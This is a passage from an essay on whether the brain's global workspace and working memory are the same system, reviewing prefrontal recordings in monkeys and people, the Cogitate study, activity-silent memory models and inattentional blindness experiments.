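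Other studies have found earlier prefrontal responses. *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex in the emergence of visual awareness* describes recordings from electrodes inside the brain while people looked for barely visible striped patterns. Prefrontal activity increased when people saw the pattern, and the increase came earlier than in previous studies, even though the design reduced the influence of preparing a movement. Baars and colleagues estimate that conscious vision occurs about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, but they cite neurons in the frontal eye fields, a prefrontal area, that start to fire after only 50 to 60 milliseconds. Prefrontal firing alone therefore doesn't indicate consciousness, so workspace theorists need to identify which kind of prefrontal activity does.

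### How monkeys store a sequence

In *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2022) studied how prefrontal neurons store several items at once. According to *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, monkeys saw targets appear in three of six places arranged in a hexagon, waited, and then looked at the same three places in order. The researchers recorded thousands of these neurons using calcium imaging, which makes active cells glow under a microscope.

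The activity of a thousand neurons at one moment can be represented as a single point in a thousand-dimensional space, with one axis for each neuron. Xie and colleagues could describe activity during the delay as the sum of three parts, one for the first location in the sequence, one for the second and one for the third. Each part lay in its own plane, or two-dimensional subspace. These subspaces were nearly at right angles to one another, so a change in one hardly affected the others. The same code also worked for new sequences.

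This finding bears on how a workspace with one content could be the same thing as a memory with three or four slots. If these subspaces belong to the workspace, the workspace can hold three locations at once, perhaps as parts of a single sequence. However, calcium signals are too slow to rule out rapid switching between the items. The result may also depend on the task. Konecky, Smith and Olson (2017), in *Monkey prefrontal neurons during Sternberg task performance*, had monkeys remember three items but only judge whether a later one matched any of them, and prefrontal firing strongly represented only the most recent item.

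Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used electrodes in monkeys to follow the items of a sequence as they arrived. Every item first appeared in a shared "entry" subspace, whatever its position in the sequence, and then moved to the memory subspace for that position. When the monkeys had to reproduce the sequence backwards, the items went to the memory subspaces in reverse. The current task controls where each item goes, so entry into memory is not automatic. Many neurons contribute to both the entry subspace and the memory subspaces.

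Workspace theory predicts that this kind of flexible routing requires consciousness, so an unseen stimulus might reach the entry subspace but should not go any further.

### The masked-sequence experiment

Wang's group, which had run both of those studies, tested this prediction with Dehaene. In *The Decomposition of Conscious Access*, Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained three monkeys to remember two of six places in order. Each target appeared for only 17 to 50 milliseconds, and a flickering mask then covered all six places for a quarter of a second. The targets' contrast ranged from 4 to 100 per cent, and about 6 per cent of trials had no targets. After 2.5 to 3.5 seconds, two of the monkeys looked at the places they remembered and the third touched them. The researchers recorded around 1,000 cells per session in two monkeys using calcium imaging, and recorded from the third using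 157 electrodes in its frontal cortex.

Dehaene described the results in his March 2026 lecture. Activity in the entry subspace rose in proportion to contrast and was present on both correct and error trials. In the memory subspaces, activity on correct trials was all-or-none. On error trials, none of the target's activity reached memory. The entry subspace already contained activity for another location, which competed with the target.

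When there was no target, activity representing the place the monkey would later choose also appeared in the entry subspace and then in memory. Dehaene suggests that the animal may "hallucinate" a target. He takes the all-or-none activity in the memory subspaces to be the signature of consciousness.

This is good evidence that the prefrontal cortex processes a stimulus in two stages, but weaker evidence that the second stage is conscious. The monkeys could not report seeing nothing, because they had to choose two places on every trial. On trials without targets, the researchers gave rewards at random. A monkey that guesses also has to choose a place and remember it until it can respond, which could produce all-or-none activity in memory without any experience of a target.

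Sorting the trials by accuracy adds to the problem, because a monkey will usually be correct only if the right place has reached memory. At the lowest contrast, the monkeys made errors on about 60 per cent of trials. Guessing would be right on at most one trial in six, so they must have had some information about the targets, but the results do not show which ones they saw. People often choose the right position for a square that they report as unseen. If monkeys do the same, those trials would count here as successful ignition.

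Zhou and colleagues also built a neural network model of the process. In the model, a control signal opens the route to one memory subspace during the first target and to the other during the second, and activity generated inside the network can compete with the target. This is a plausible mechanism for storing each item in the correct subspace, but it would work just as well if none of the items were conscious.

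Dehaene is less certain about the entry subspace. Its activity might be an unconscious stage of competition that reflects what is happening in the temporal and parietal lobes, in which case it would resemble IDA's preconscious buffer. Or it might reflect a brief awareness of something vague. A monkey could then be conscious of a target that never entered working memory, which is incompatible with the identity view.

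Another experiment on monkeys gives more reason to doubt that prefrontal activity about an image means the animal is conscious of it. The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026) reports on a preprint in which brain activity that tracked an image did not always coincide with awareness of it. According to Hou's *猴子神经信号揭示：眼不见，不代表脑不知* (2026), Doris Tsao's group showed a face to one of a monkey's eyes and, a few seconds later, a different face to the other eye. People in this situation report seeing only the second face. In recordings from the monkeys' temporal and prefrontal cortex, activity switched between the patterns for the two faces up to 15 times a second, and the two signals were about equally strong.

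The researchers inferred what the monkeys saw from what people report seeing. If that inference is right, an unseen face can produce a strong and specific signal in these recordings. But the unseen pattern kept giving way to the other one, so workspace theorists could reply that ignition requires activity to last longer.

### Reporting a stimulus requires memory

When experimenters ask people whether they saw a stimulus, someone who saw it has to keep it in mind while deciding on a rating and waiting to respond, and so has more to remember than someone who saw nothing. *What's up with Prefrontal Cortex?* points out that a difference in prefrontal activity between seen and unseen trials could therefore come from attention or working memory. If it does, finding the same activity in memory tasks would not be surprising.

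Decoding what a person saw, rather than whether they saw anything, rules out some of these alternatives. But Block argues that the decoded activity may reflect a thought that follows perception. Someone who sees a face may also think about it, and a decoder could detect either the perception or the thought.

Experimenters can also avoid asking for a report. In 2014, Stefan Frässle and colleagues showed each eye a different moving pattern, so people's perception switched back and forth between the two. In one condition, people reported each switch by pressing a button. In another, they just watched, and the researchers inferred the switches from their eye movements and pupil size. Much of the frontal activity that accompanied the switches disappeared when people did not have to report them. Other experiments without reports have typically found less widespread prefrontal activity too.

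Michel, in *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex*, rejects the argument that reporting explains the apparent role of the prefrontal cortex in consciousness. Prefrontal activity is weaker when people do not report what they see, but the activity that remains might be enough for conscious access. People may also keep thinking about what they see, or remembering it, without reporting it. Experiments that remove the report therefore show that reporting adds to prefrontal activity, but not that it accounts for all of it.

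The same difficulty affects a test that clinicians use with unresponsive patients. Dehaene describes late, widespread responses to unusual sequences of sounds, which occur only in patients who are conscious to some degree or will soon recover. But a brain can register a sequence as unusual only if it retains something about the earlier ones. The response could therefore indicate consciousness, memory or both.

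### The Cogitate experiment

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) is the largest test of the neuronal workspace theory's predictions about the prefrontal cortex. In this adversarial collaboration, supporters of the workspace theory and of integrated information theory agreed on predictions in advance, and neutral teams collected the data. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself and locates it mainly towards the back of the brain.

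Of the study's 256 participants, 120 had brain scans, 102 had MEG recordings, and 34 were patients with electrodes inside their brains. They saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for two rare targets. The main analysis of timing used pictures from categories that did not matter to the task at that point, so participants did not need to report or remember them. All the pictures were easy to see.

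Workspace theorists predicted a burst of prefrontal activity 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appeared, and another when it disappeared. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pattern. The same analysis could detect the pattern, since it found it at ten electrodes in visual areas. A more exploratory analysis found one prefrontal electrode that responded to both events, but it responded 0.15 seconds after each, earlier than predicted.

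The prefrontal activity also carried limited information about what people saw. A decoder using electrodes in this region distinguished faces from objects about 70 per cent of the time, compared with over 95 per cent for electrodes towards the back of the brain. It could not determine which way a face was pointing, and a separate analysis found no information about which particular face or object people were looking at. Yet people were presumably conscious of these details.

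Results were mixed on whether the prefrontal cortex communicates with visual areas. The planned measure showed no sign of the predicted synchrony, but an exploratory measure showed connections at the predicted time. Integrated information theory also failed a test, because activity in visual areas did not stay synchronised while people looked at the pictures.

Workspace theorists have a reply about the missing second burst. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which Naccache co-wrote, states that ignition should occur at the end of a stimulus only if the person is aware of the ending. People who were watching for targets might not have noticed exactly when each picture disappeared. This is possible, but the theory's supporters had agreed to the original prediction, and replacing a picture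 with a blank screen is a large visual change.

Block argues that theories like the global workspace need the prefrontal cortex to hold only pointers to what the visual areas represent, rather than a second copy. A pointer would make the details of a face available without containing them, which could explain the missing details. But this explanation makes the theory harder to test, because failing to decode a conscious detail from the prefrontal cortex would no longer count against it.

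Accounts of the workspace also disagree about what should happen between the two bursts. Cogitate tested the prediction that prefrontal activity returns to baseline while the person continues to see the picture, and that the information remains in a latent form. Gibbons and colleagues instead predict that the workspace actively maintains a content for as long as the person is conscious of it. This agrees with Dehaene's lecture, in which a content that becomes inactive also becomes unconscious. However, their prediction fits the recordings less well, because the prefrontal information about faces and objects lasted only about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, even when the picture stayed for 1.5 seconds.

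One possible explanation is that conscious access ends while the picture is still being shown. *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period* (2026) considers this possibility and notes that earlier studies did not directly measure when access occurred. If access comes in short episodes, we should expect a brief prefrontal response. But if consciousness is simply entry into the workspace, as Dehaene and Naccache hold, people would then stop being conscious of a picture while they were still looking at it.

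The Cogitate results also count against the idea that prefrontal activity comes only from reporting or from an instruction to remember. The prefrontal cortex responded to pictures that people did not have to report or remember, and its activity varied with the kind of picture. The consortium could not rule out that people still paid some attention to the categories. The study also did not compare these pictures with unseen ones, as Gibbons and colleagues note, so the response could reflect visual processing rather than consciousness.

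### Damage and stimulation

If memory and conscious access both depend on the same prefrontal activity, damage that prevents one should also prevent the other. Jacobsen's results in monkeys suggested that memory needs the prefrontal cortex. The evidence from people is less clear. In 2016, Wayne Mackey, Clayton Curtis and others tested patients who had lost part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the human counterpart of the area where Funahashi found persistent firing. The patients were about as accurate as healthy people when they looked at a remembered location. Patients with damage slightly further back, in the precentral sulcus, were less accurate.

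In 2009, Antoine Del Cul, Dehaene and others tested conscious perception in patients with prefrontal damage by showing them masked digits. The patients needed a longer interval before the mask to see the digits, which suggests that the prefrontal cortex contributes to conscious access. But the damage affected what they reported seeing more than how well they identified the digits, and they could still see digits. The damage may have made conscious access harder, or made the patients more reluctant to say they had seen something.

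Neither study is decisive. The neuronal workspace also includes parts of the parietal and temporal lobes, so the rest of the network might compensate for a small injury. Brains also reorganise after damage. The studies show that some prefrontal injuries can spare a simple kind of working memory and that others only partly impair conscious perception. They do not compare both abilities in the same patients, which would better test whether the two depend on the same tissue.

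Electrical stimulation tests the role of the prefrontal cortex more directly. Omri Raccah and colleagues reviewed studies in which doctors stimulated the brain, and concluded that the prefrontal cortex does not play a causal role in consciousness. Baars and colleagues reply that stimulating this region did produce conscious experiences in some of the same studies. They add that Baars's theory does not require the prefrontal cortex for conscious vision, because a broadcast can begin in many parts of the brain. This second point defends Baars's version of the theory better than Dehaene and Changeux's, which gives the prefrontal cortex a larger role.

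### What a shared signature could prove

If the same prefrontal activity accompanies conscious access and working memory, one explanation is that they share a mechanism. Ignition would make a stimulus conscious, and the same active state would keep it in memory. A shared mechanism would support the identity view, or Dehaene's view that the workspace is the active part of working memory. If there is one, interrupting the activity should remove an item from both consciousness and working memory.

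Entry into memory and entry into consciousness could also have a common cause. Attention might strengthen a stimulus enough for it to become conscious and, separately, for the brain to store it. The gate that Chen and colleagues found could do something similar by sending a stimulus to memory while other connections made it conscious. The early activity would look the same in both cases, but interrupting memory after that point could leave the conscious experience intact.

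Finally, the similarity could result from a confound. If people have to remember a stimulus in order to report it, experiments on consciousness will also detect activity related to memory, even if the two have nothing else in common. This probably explains some of the overlap, since prefrontal activity shrinks when people do not have to report. It does not easily explain why the prefrontal cortex also responds to pictures that people have no reason to report or remember.

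The evidence that the global workspace and working memory overlap is stronger when a stimulus arrives than later. Visible stimuli produce an initial prefrontal response whether or not people have to remember them. This response fades within half a second while people simply look at a picture, but monkeys' prefrontal cortex retains information about a sequence while they wait to reproduce it. These findings fit a shared process for entering consciousness and memory better than a single state that supports both throughout.

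Gibbons and colleagues plan to stimulate the prefrontal cortex in monkeys and silence it in mice while the animals see or hear easily noticeable stimuli. Workspace theory predicts that this will change how other regions represent the stimuli. The experiment could show that the prefrontal cortex has a causal role in processing them, but it could not distinguish a shared mechanism from a common cause, because it does not test whether the animals remember a stimulus after a delay.

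## Whether memory needs continuous activity during the delay

In the experiment with the faint grey square, the signal for an unseen square's position vanished after about half a second, yet people could still locate the square after four seconds. Even when they had seen the square, the signal came and went during the delay. These results suggest that neurons don't have to keep firing for an item to stay in memory. If they did, the same firing could also keep the item in the global workspace, which would suit the view that working memory and the workspace are identical. In 2008, Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed a model in which the connections between neurons carry a memory across gaps in firing.

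### How a synapse could store an item

A neuron passes on a signal by releasing a chemical, neurotransmitter, at its synapses. Each spike uses up some of the supply, which takes a fraction of a second to recover. Calcium also builds up at the synapse, and for a second or more afterwards each new spike releases a larger share of whatever is left. In the model, the facilitation variable u is the share of the available transmitter that a spike releases, and the resource variable x is the fraction of the full supply that is available. For a group of neurons firing at a rate A, *Exact neural mass model for synaptic-based working memory* (2020) describes the two effects as follows:

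du/dt = (U − u)/τ_f + U(1 − u)A

dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ_d − uxA

In each equation, the first term returns the variable to its resting value (U for u, 1 for x), and the second term adds the effect of firing. The simulations use U = 0.2, τ_f = 1.5 seconds and τ_d = 0.2 seconds, so the supply recovers much faster than the facilitation fades.

A single spike raises u by U(1 − u), so three spikes in quick succession raise it from 0.2 to 0.36, then 0.49, then 0.59. If the neurons then stop firing, A is zero and u decays exponentially from its starting value u₀:

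u(t) = U + (u₀ − U)e^(−t/τ_f)

Starting from 0.6, u falls to 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.37 = 0.35 after 1.5 seconds and to 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.135 = 0.25 after 3 seconds. The strength of the connection also depends on the supply, because each spike releases the product ux. If the burst of spikes leaves x at 0.25, the connection changes like this:

| Seconds since the burst | u | x | Strength (ux) |
|---|---|---|---|
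| 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The connection's strength at rest is 0.2. It is below that level just after the burst, more than double it half a second later, and only about a quarter above it after three seconds. The memory needs refreshing to last much longer.

Refreshing works because the neurons that represent an item fire together, which strengthens the connections among them. If a signal then excites all the neurons equally, that group is the most likely to start firing, because its members excite one another more than other neurons do. The firing raises u again. Random fluctuations in activity can have the same effect without an outside signal. An item can stay in memory indefinitely in this way even if its neurons are silent for most of the delay.

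*A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* applies the model to seen and unseen squares. In the simulations, a network received a brief target, a mask and, three seconds later, a recall signal that was the same for all positions. When the mask was weak, the neurons for the target's position reactivated spontaneously during the delay. When the mask was stronger than a critical level, they stayed silent until the recall signal, which could still retrieve the position. With the mask near that level and random noise added, the neurons reactivated during the delay in 2,035 of 4,000 runs. In the other runs, the answers still clustered around the target, but with more errors. So one mechanism could produce accurate memory for seen squares and poorer memory for unseen ones.

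These simulations used a time constant of 4 seconds for the synaptic change. With the 1.5 seconds used above, only 7 per cent of the increase in u would remain after a four-second delay, compared with 37 per cent. The trace should weaken with either value, yet people located unseen squares about as often after four seconds as immediately. The model can accommodate this if recall needs the correct position to have only a slight advantage over the others, but it does not predict it.

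### Bringing a silent memory back

If the model is right, a signal with no information about the remembered item should be able to reactivate it. Mark Stokes described how to test this in *'Activity-silent' working memory in prefrontal cortex*. The experimenter presents the same neutral stimulus on every trial, so if the brain's response depends on what the subject is remembering, the network must have been in a different state beforehand. Stokes and his colleagues had already found such differences in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys.

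Wolff, Jochim and colleagues, in *Dynamic hidden states underlying working memory guided behaviour* (2017), used this method on people and called it "pinging" the brain. They could no longer detect the remembered item in ordinary recordings, but a flash of meaningless visual input made it detectable again. The information revealed by the flash also predicted how well people remembered, so the hidden state was probably part of the memory they were using.

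Rose, LaRocque and colleagues (2016), in *Reactivation of latent working memories with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, had people remember two items, then cued them which one they would need first. Signs of the other item in their brain activity fell to baseline, but a single magnetic pulse to the head briefly restored them. The pulse had this effect only while the item might still be needed for a second test.

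That last result is hard to explain by passive decay alone. But Fulvio and Postle (2020) point out in *Cognitive Control, Not Time, Determines the Status of Items in Working Memory* that the items people no longer needed had also been in memory for longer. They concluded from their own experiments that control, not time, makes the difference. So people can apparently change the status of an item that shows no activity, although the cue might do this by briefly reactivating the item.

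Pinging has given less consistent results for items that people are not attending to. In *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states*, Kandemir, Wilhelm and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people to remember two colours and then indicated which one mattered. The response to the ping revealed both colours, whereas brain rhythms of 8 to 12 cycles per second revealed only the relevant one. This fits the idea that the other colour was dormant. However, earlier experiments with striped patterns had not found the irrelevant item in the response to the ping.

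It is also unclear what a ping does. Karabay, Wolff and colleagues (2025) describe two possibilities in *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout*. The ping may reveal connections that hold the item, or it may make weak activity that was there all along stand out from the noise. In the second case, the item was active throughout the delay, but researchers could not detect it. Magnetic pulses might also work in either way.

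### Bursts and gaps on single trials

Recordings from inside the brain avoid some of this uncertainty. In 2016, Mikael Lundqvist and colleagues reported that neural activity in monkeys during a memory delay came in brief bursts of fast rhythms. The bursts occurred at different times on different trials, so averaging the trials made them look like steady activity. They became more frequent towards the end of the delay, when the monkey was about to need the memory.

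Most of the rhythms that weaken when people consciously remember something are slower ones, which also occur in bursts. In Lundqvist's recordings, these slow bursts became rarer when the fast bursts occurred. *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* suggests that fewer slow bursts, averaged over many trials, would look like the weakening that lasted throughout the delay on seen trials. The apparently continuous sign of conscious access may therefore be intermittent on any one trial. Dehaene notes that Lundqvist's work would similarly imply that most working memories are unconscious most of the time, but he objects that one electrode may go quiet while other neurons continue to hold the item.

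To check this, researchers need to record many neurons at once. In *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024) recorded from the prefrontal cortex of three monkeys, using probes with 384 active contacts. They recorded an average of 329 units (single neurons or small clusters) per session across 25 sessions. A square appeared for a twentieth of a second in one of eight places, and after about 1.5 seconds the monkey had to look where it had been.

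When activity was averaged over trials, many neurons fired throughout the delay, as in Funahashi's experiments. To study single trials, Panichello and colleagues trained a decoder to distinguish each location from the opposite one and measured the decoder's confidence from moment to moment. The confidence repeatedly fell to chance and recovered. In 19 of the 25 sessions, two distinct levels of confidence described the data better than random variation around a single level.

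The "On" states, in which the decoder could identify the location, lasted 192 milliseconds on average, and the "Off" states lasted 146. Given the average number of states per trial, this amounts to about 0.45 seconds On and 0.55 seconds Off, with the rest too ambiguous to classify. The researchers used half the units to identify the states. In the other half, the remembered location explained 8.2 per cent of the variation in firing during On states but only 0.7 per cent during Off states, when firing also fell to its usual background level. The neurons therefore went quiet together, which answers Dehaene's objection for this small part of the brain.

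Panichello and colleagues also looked for pairs of neurons in which one tended to fire within 10 milliseconds of the other, a sign that they may be connected. Different pairs did this depending on the remembered location, even during Off states. Pairs in which both neurons had responded to a location when it appeared, and seemed connected while the monkey remembered it, were 2.5 times as common as expected by chance. The synaptic model predicts this, because neurons that respond together should strengthen their connections.

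This is good evidence for the model, but it is indirect because the researchers inferred the connections from spike timing. During On states, the connections did not depend reliably on the location, although the strengthened synapses should still have been there. The Off states are also short. In the calculation above, u would fall only from 0.6 to about 0.56 during a gap of 146 milliseconds. A memory in the model easily survives such gaps, but finding them does not show that a synapse can hold a memory of an unseen square through several seconds of silence.

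### What apparent silence could hide

Weak activity is less of a concern for these recordings than for MEG. To check whether the same neurons used a different code during Off states, Panichello and colleagues trained a separate decoder on those states alone. It did not perform reliably above chance on other Off states. The MEG study of unseen squares had no comparable check on individual neurons.

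Storage in other regions is harder to rule out, because each probe recorded along less than four millimetres of tissue. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* describes human neurons that fell silent and later became active again. It suggests that temporal, parietal or prefrontal areas might hold the item in the meantime, or that synapses or other firing patterns within the medial temporal lobe might. This matters for workspace theory because the neuronal workspace extends across much of the brain, so silence in one part does not show that the item has left the workspace.

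Silent storage may also not be specific to working memory. Everything a person knows is stored without continuous firing, and in 2021 Andre Beukers and colleagues suggested that supposedly activity-silent working memory could be ordinary episodic memory. On this explanation, people stop holding the item in mind and later recall the event in which they encountered it. *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* similarly suggests that silent storage may be a general property of memory. It cites experiments in which people recognised unseen stimuli minutes later, when the synaptic changes in its model would have faded.

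Studies of people with damage to the hippocampal system could test whether dormant items are episodic memories. If they are, these patients should lose an item whenever its activity stops, even after only a few seconds. If short-lived changes in other areas store the items, the patients should be able to recover them. The answer would also affect Baars and Franklin's model, in which only conscious events enter episodic memory. An unseen square would contradict the model if it were stored in episodic memory, but not if it were held in a preconscious buffer.

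### Activity during the delay for items people did not see

Dehaene's account would face a different problem if unseen items produced lasting activity. In *Tracking the Unconscious* (2026), Gambarota, Luria and colleagues used scalp electrodes to look for such activity in 24 people. An arrow indicated which side of the screen to remember. A striped patch then appeared on each side for 33 milliseconds, followed by masks for 350 milliseconds and a blank screen for 900. People then judged whether a new patch had the same orientation as the one they had been told to remember, and rated how well they had seen the original.

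When people remember items on one side of a display, electrical activity at the back of the head is more negative on the opposite side. This difference, called contralateral delay activity, grows with the number of items up to about three or four, so many researchers use it to measure visual working memory.

When people said they had not seen the orientation, they were right an estimated 56 per cent of the time. On these trials, delay activity averaged −0.80 microvolts when they were right and 0.16 when they were wrong, a reliable difference. The activity was about as strong on correct unseen trials as on correct trials with a brief glimpse. Gambarota and colleagues conclude that neurons actively maintain unseen information, at least at first.

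These results warrant caution because only 14 participants had enough usable trials for this analysis, and their estimated accuracy on unseen trials was 54 per cent, which was not reliably above chance. The researchers had also told participants to give the lowest rating whenever they had not seen the orientation, even if they had noticed something, so "unseen" did not always mean they had missed the patch.

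The most serious difficulty is that delay activity also occurred on trials with no patch, when there was no orientation to store. When people gave these trials the lowest rating, the activity was −0.54 microvolts, not reliably different from that on correct unseen trials. It might have reflected attention to one side, the appearance of the mask or an imagined patch. Gambarota and colleagues argue that delay activity does not reflect mere guesses, but then it is unclear what it reflected when there was only a mask. The difference between correct and incorrect answers still needs an explanation, and a larger replication would show whether it is real.

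Even if it is, the result does not rule out dormant storage, because the interval from the patch to the test lasted about 1.3 seconds, and earlier experiments had found roughly a second of fading activity before the silent period, for both seen and unseen stimuli. The result would be more of a problem for the claim that people can always report an item that is active in working memory.

### Rotating a location that nobody saw

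In 2019, Trübutschek, Dehaene and two colleagues adapted the experiment with the square to test whether people could manipulate an unseen location as well as store it. This time the masked square appeared in one of 24 places around the circle. *Put your activity-silent non-conscious working memory to work* (2019), a summary from CEA, the research organisation that ran the study, describes the rest of the task. Halfway through a three-second delay, a symbol showed people which location to report. An equals sign meant the square's own location, and the letters D and G meant the places 120 degrees clockwise and anticlockwise from it.

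People did better than chance on unseen trials, even when they had to rotate the location. On its own, this result looks like unconscious mental manipulation. The researchers used MEG to test whether the signs of conscious processing were absent.

Before the symbol appeared, the rhythms of 13 to 30 cycles per second weakened mainly on seen trials, and the signal for the square's location faded almost completely, much as in the earlier experiment. After the symbol appeared, the rhythms weakened on both seen and unseen trials, more than they had on seen trials before it.

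The researchers then looked for a signal of the location that people would have had to rotate to reach their answer. For example, someone who was told to rotate clockwise and chose location 12 should have started from location 4. A signal for this starting location appeared around the time of the symbol and then shifted to the location the person would choose. This happened in the same way on seen and unseen trials. Dehaene concludes that people consciously tried to recover the unseen location, which reactivated the dormant trace, and then consciously rotated the location.

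In *Make the Unconscious Explicit to Boost the Science of Consciousness*, Eriksson, Fontan and Pedale (2020) identify a weakness in this argument. A fifth of the trials had no square, and brain activity after the symbol did not differ between these trials and those with a seen or unseen square. The weakened rhythms therefore cannot be a specific sign of recovering a stored location. They also argue that the experiment never isolated the activity involved in manipulation, even when people had seen the square, so its failure to find unconscious manipulation is weak evidence against it. They accept that Dehaene's interpretation may be right but call it speculative.

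The trials without a square are less of a problem if people consciously rotated something on every trial. They always had to answer, so when they remembered nothing they presumably picked a place and rotated that. The weakened rhythms would then reflect conscious work on the task, whatever was being rotated. This would explain why the rhythms looked the same on all trials, but we could not then use them to tell whether the trace of the square became conscious.

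The shifting signal is more informative because it concerns the particular place that led to the answer. It suggests that active neurons represented this place during the rotation. But it does not show that the person was conscious of the place, and on many unseen trials the place would have been wrong.

Perhaps the simplest explanation is that the dormant trace influenced a conscious guess. When the symbol appeared, the trace made people more likely to choose a starting place near the square, and they consciously rotated their choice. They would then have been conscious of a location without having experienced seeing the square, so they could truthfully rate the square as unseen. As Dehaene holds, the rotation would be conscious. This explanation also resembles the objection that people guess early and remember the guess, except that here they guess only after the symbol appears.

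The experiment does not rule out unconscious rotation alongside the conscious effort. Researchers could test for it by giving participants another conscious task during the second half of the delay. If participants still rotated unseen locations better than chance, with no sign of conscious work on the location, the result would count against Dehaene's explanation.

### Dehaene's position in 2026

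In his March 2026 lecture, Dehaene used these results to argue that people can always report an item that is active in working memory, that dormant items are unconscious, and that people can manipulate only active items.

The evidence for these claims varies in strength. Manipulating an item very likely requires active neurons, because a pattern of synaptic strengths cannot change one location into another until the neurons fire. But neurons can fire without the person being conscious of the item. An unseen square produces activity for about half a second, so the first claim can be true only of activity that has ignited the workspace. Researchers therefore need a way to recognise ignition that does not depend on whether the person can report the item.

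The claim about dormant items is also hard to test by asking people. The question itself could reactivate a remembered digit, so the person could report it whether or not it was conscious a moment earlier.

If the account is right, the identity view can be true only if working memory excludes dormant items. Panichello and colleagues' results make this definition awkward. Under it, unless other regions stayed active, a location would leave and re-enter working memory several times in 1.5 seconds, even though the monkey remembered it without difficulty. Carruthers could reply that the rest of the workspace kept the location active. If so, recordings from many regions at once should show that the location is always active somewhere in the workspace.

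Dehaene's view that the workspace is the active part of working memory fits the evidence more easily, because it allows the signs of access to disappear and return. The view that working memory supplies candidates to the workspace is also consistent with the evidence. A location held dormant in memory can influence what people consciously rotate, which is a clear example of such supply. But this does not show that all conscious content is drawn from a memory store, as it is in IDA.

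The two-systems view is harder to assess. The rotation experiment does not support it, since people showed signs of conscious work when they had to manipulate an unseen location, but the view does not require unconscious manipulation. Lasting activity for unseen items would favour it over Dehaene's account if Gambarota and colleagues' result holds up in a larger sample and the activity is absent on trials without a patch.

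The model suggests a possible mechanism for Baars and Franklin's view that conscious broadcasts drive working memory. Dehaene labels the model's spontaneous reactivations "conscious rehearsal", and each one could be a broadcast that renews the synaptic trace. The On states in monkeys last about as long as Baars's estimate for a broadcast, 100 to 200 milliseconds. However, reactivation in the model needs only random activity among connected neurons, with no broadcast to the rest of the brain. If the reactivations are broadcasts, each should briefly occupy the workspace, so a faint stimulus should be harder to notice during a reactivation than between reactivations.

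## How a full working memory affects what people notice

If a remembered item occupies the global workspace, people should notice less around them while they remember it. Psychologists test this by giving people something to remember and showing them something else before testing their memory. On the identity view, noticing should get worse with each extra item and stay worse until people can forget the items. Baars and Franklin would expect an impairment only while people are rehearsing the items, and Dehaene only while the items are active. If people can move a set of items out of the focus of attention, as Cowan proposes, they should soon notice about as much as usual.

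### Missing an object in plain view

People who are busy with one thing often fail to notice another that is clearly visible, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In a video by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, viewers count basketball passes while a person in a gorilla suit walks through the game. In *Individual Differences in Susceptibility to Inattentional Blindness*, 58 per cent of viewers noticed the gorilla. Unlike a masked square, the gorilla is neither faint nor brief, so people miss it because of what they are attending to. Researchers can therefore keep the display the same, vary what people have to remember, and see whether they miss more.

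*Visual Short-Term Memory Load Suppresses Temporo-Parietal Junction Activity and Induces Inattentional Blindness* reports that people who had to remember more visual items were worse at noticing an unexpected object. The extra items also suppressed activity in the right temporo-parietal junction, a region that helps draw attention to new events. If this suppression causes the blindness, a memory load may work by making new events less likely to draw attention, rather than by filling the workspace. The object would then fail to compete for entry to the workspace, even though there might still be room for it.

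Two of the same researchers later compared holding information with manipulating it. Sixty-two people heard five consonants and had to remember them in either the order they heard them or alphabetical order. On one trial, half a second into the delay, a white clover appeared without warning for 60 milliseconds, well away from the centre of the screen. A second and a half later, people answered questions about whether they had seen anything unusual and where. Thirty-five per cent of those only holding the letters missed the clover, compared with 68 per cent of those alphabetising them.

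Alphabetising letters is also harder than holding them in memory, so two further experiments tested the effects of manipulation and difficulty separately. In one, the clover appeared seven and a half seconds after the letters, when people should have finished rearranging them. The alphabetisers still made more memory errors, but they no longer missed the clover more often. In the other, alphabetisers had four letters while the others held five, which made the memory tasks about equally hard. Of the alphabetisers, 61 per cent missed the clover, compared with 28 per cent of the others, though each group had only 18 people.

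That last result is a problem for the simplest form of the identity view, because the people with fewer letters in working memory noticed less. Carruthers could reply that alphabetising adds intermediate results, such as half-sorted lists, to working memory. Dehaene's account explains the difference more directly. Letters that people merely hold can go dormant part of the time, but letters must be active while people rearrange them.

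The experiments do not show how much holding letters in mind matters on its own, because everyone who was not expecting the clover was also remembering something. People missed the clover much less often when told to watch for it during the memory task, so someone holding five letters can still notice a brief flash if they are looking out for it. But even among people who expected the clover, those alphabetising four letters did worse than those holding five.

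People who only held the letters in memory missed the clover about as often late in the delay as early in it. The identity view predicts this, but so does Baars and Franklin's view if people kept rehearsing the letters, as they probably did.

### Memory loads that make people notice more

The letters were spoken and the clover was visual, so the tasks probably competed at a stage that serves more than one sense, as a workspace would. But some memory loads have the opposite effect on noticing. The psychologist Nilli Lavie's load theory offers an explanation, which Konstantinou, Beal and colleagues set out in detail in *Working memory load and distraction* (2014).

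In load theory, perception has a limited capacity but always uses all of it. Working memory holds the person's priorities, such as reading a name and ignoring a face. Relevant things get capacity first, and irrelevant things get whatever is left. A more demanding display should therefore reduce distraction. Loading working memory's control functions should increase it, because people are less able to keep their priorities in mind.

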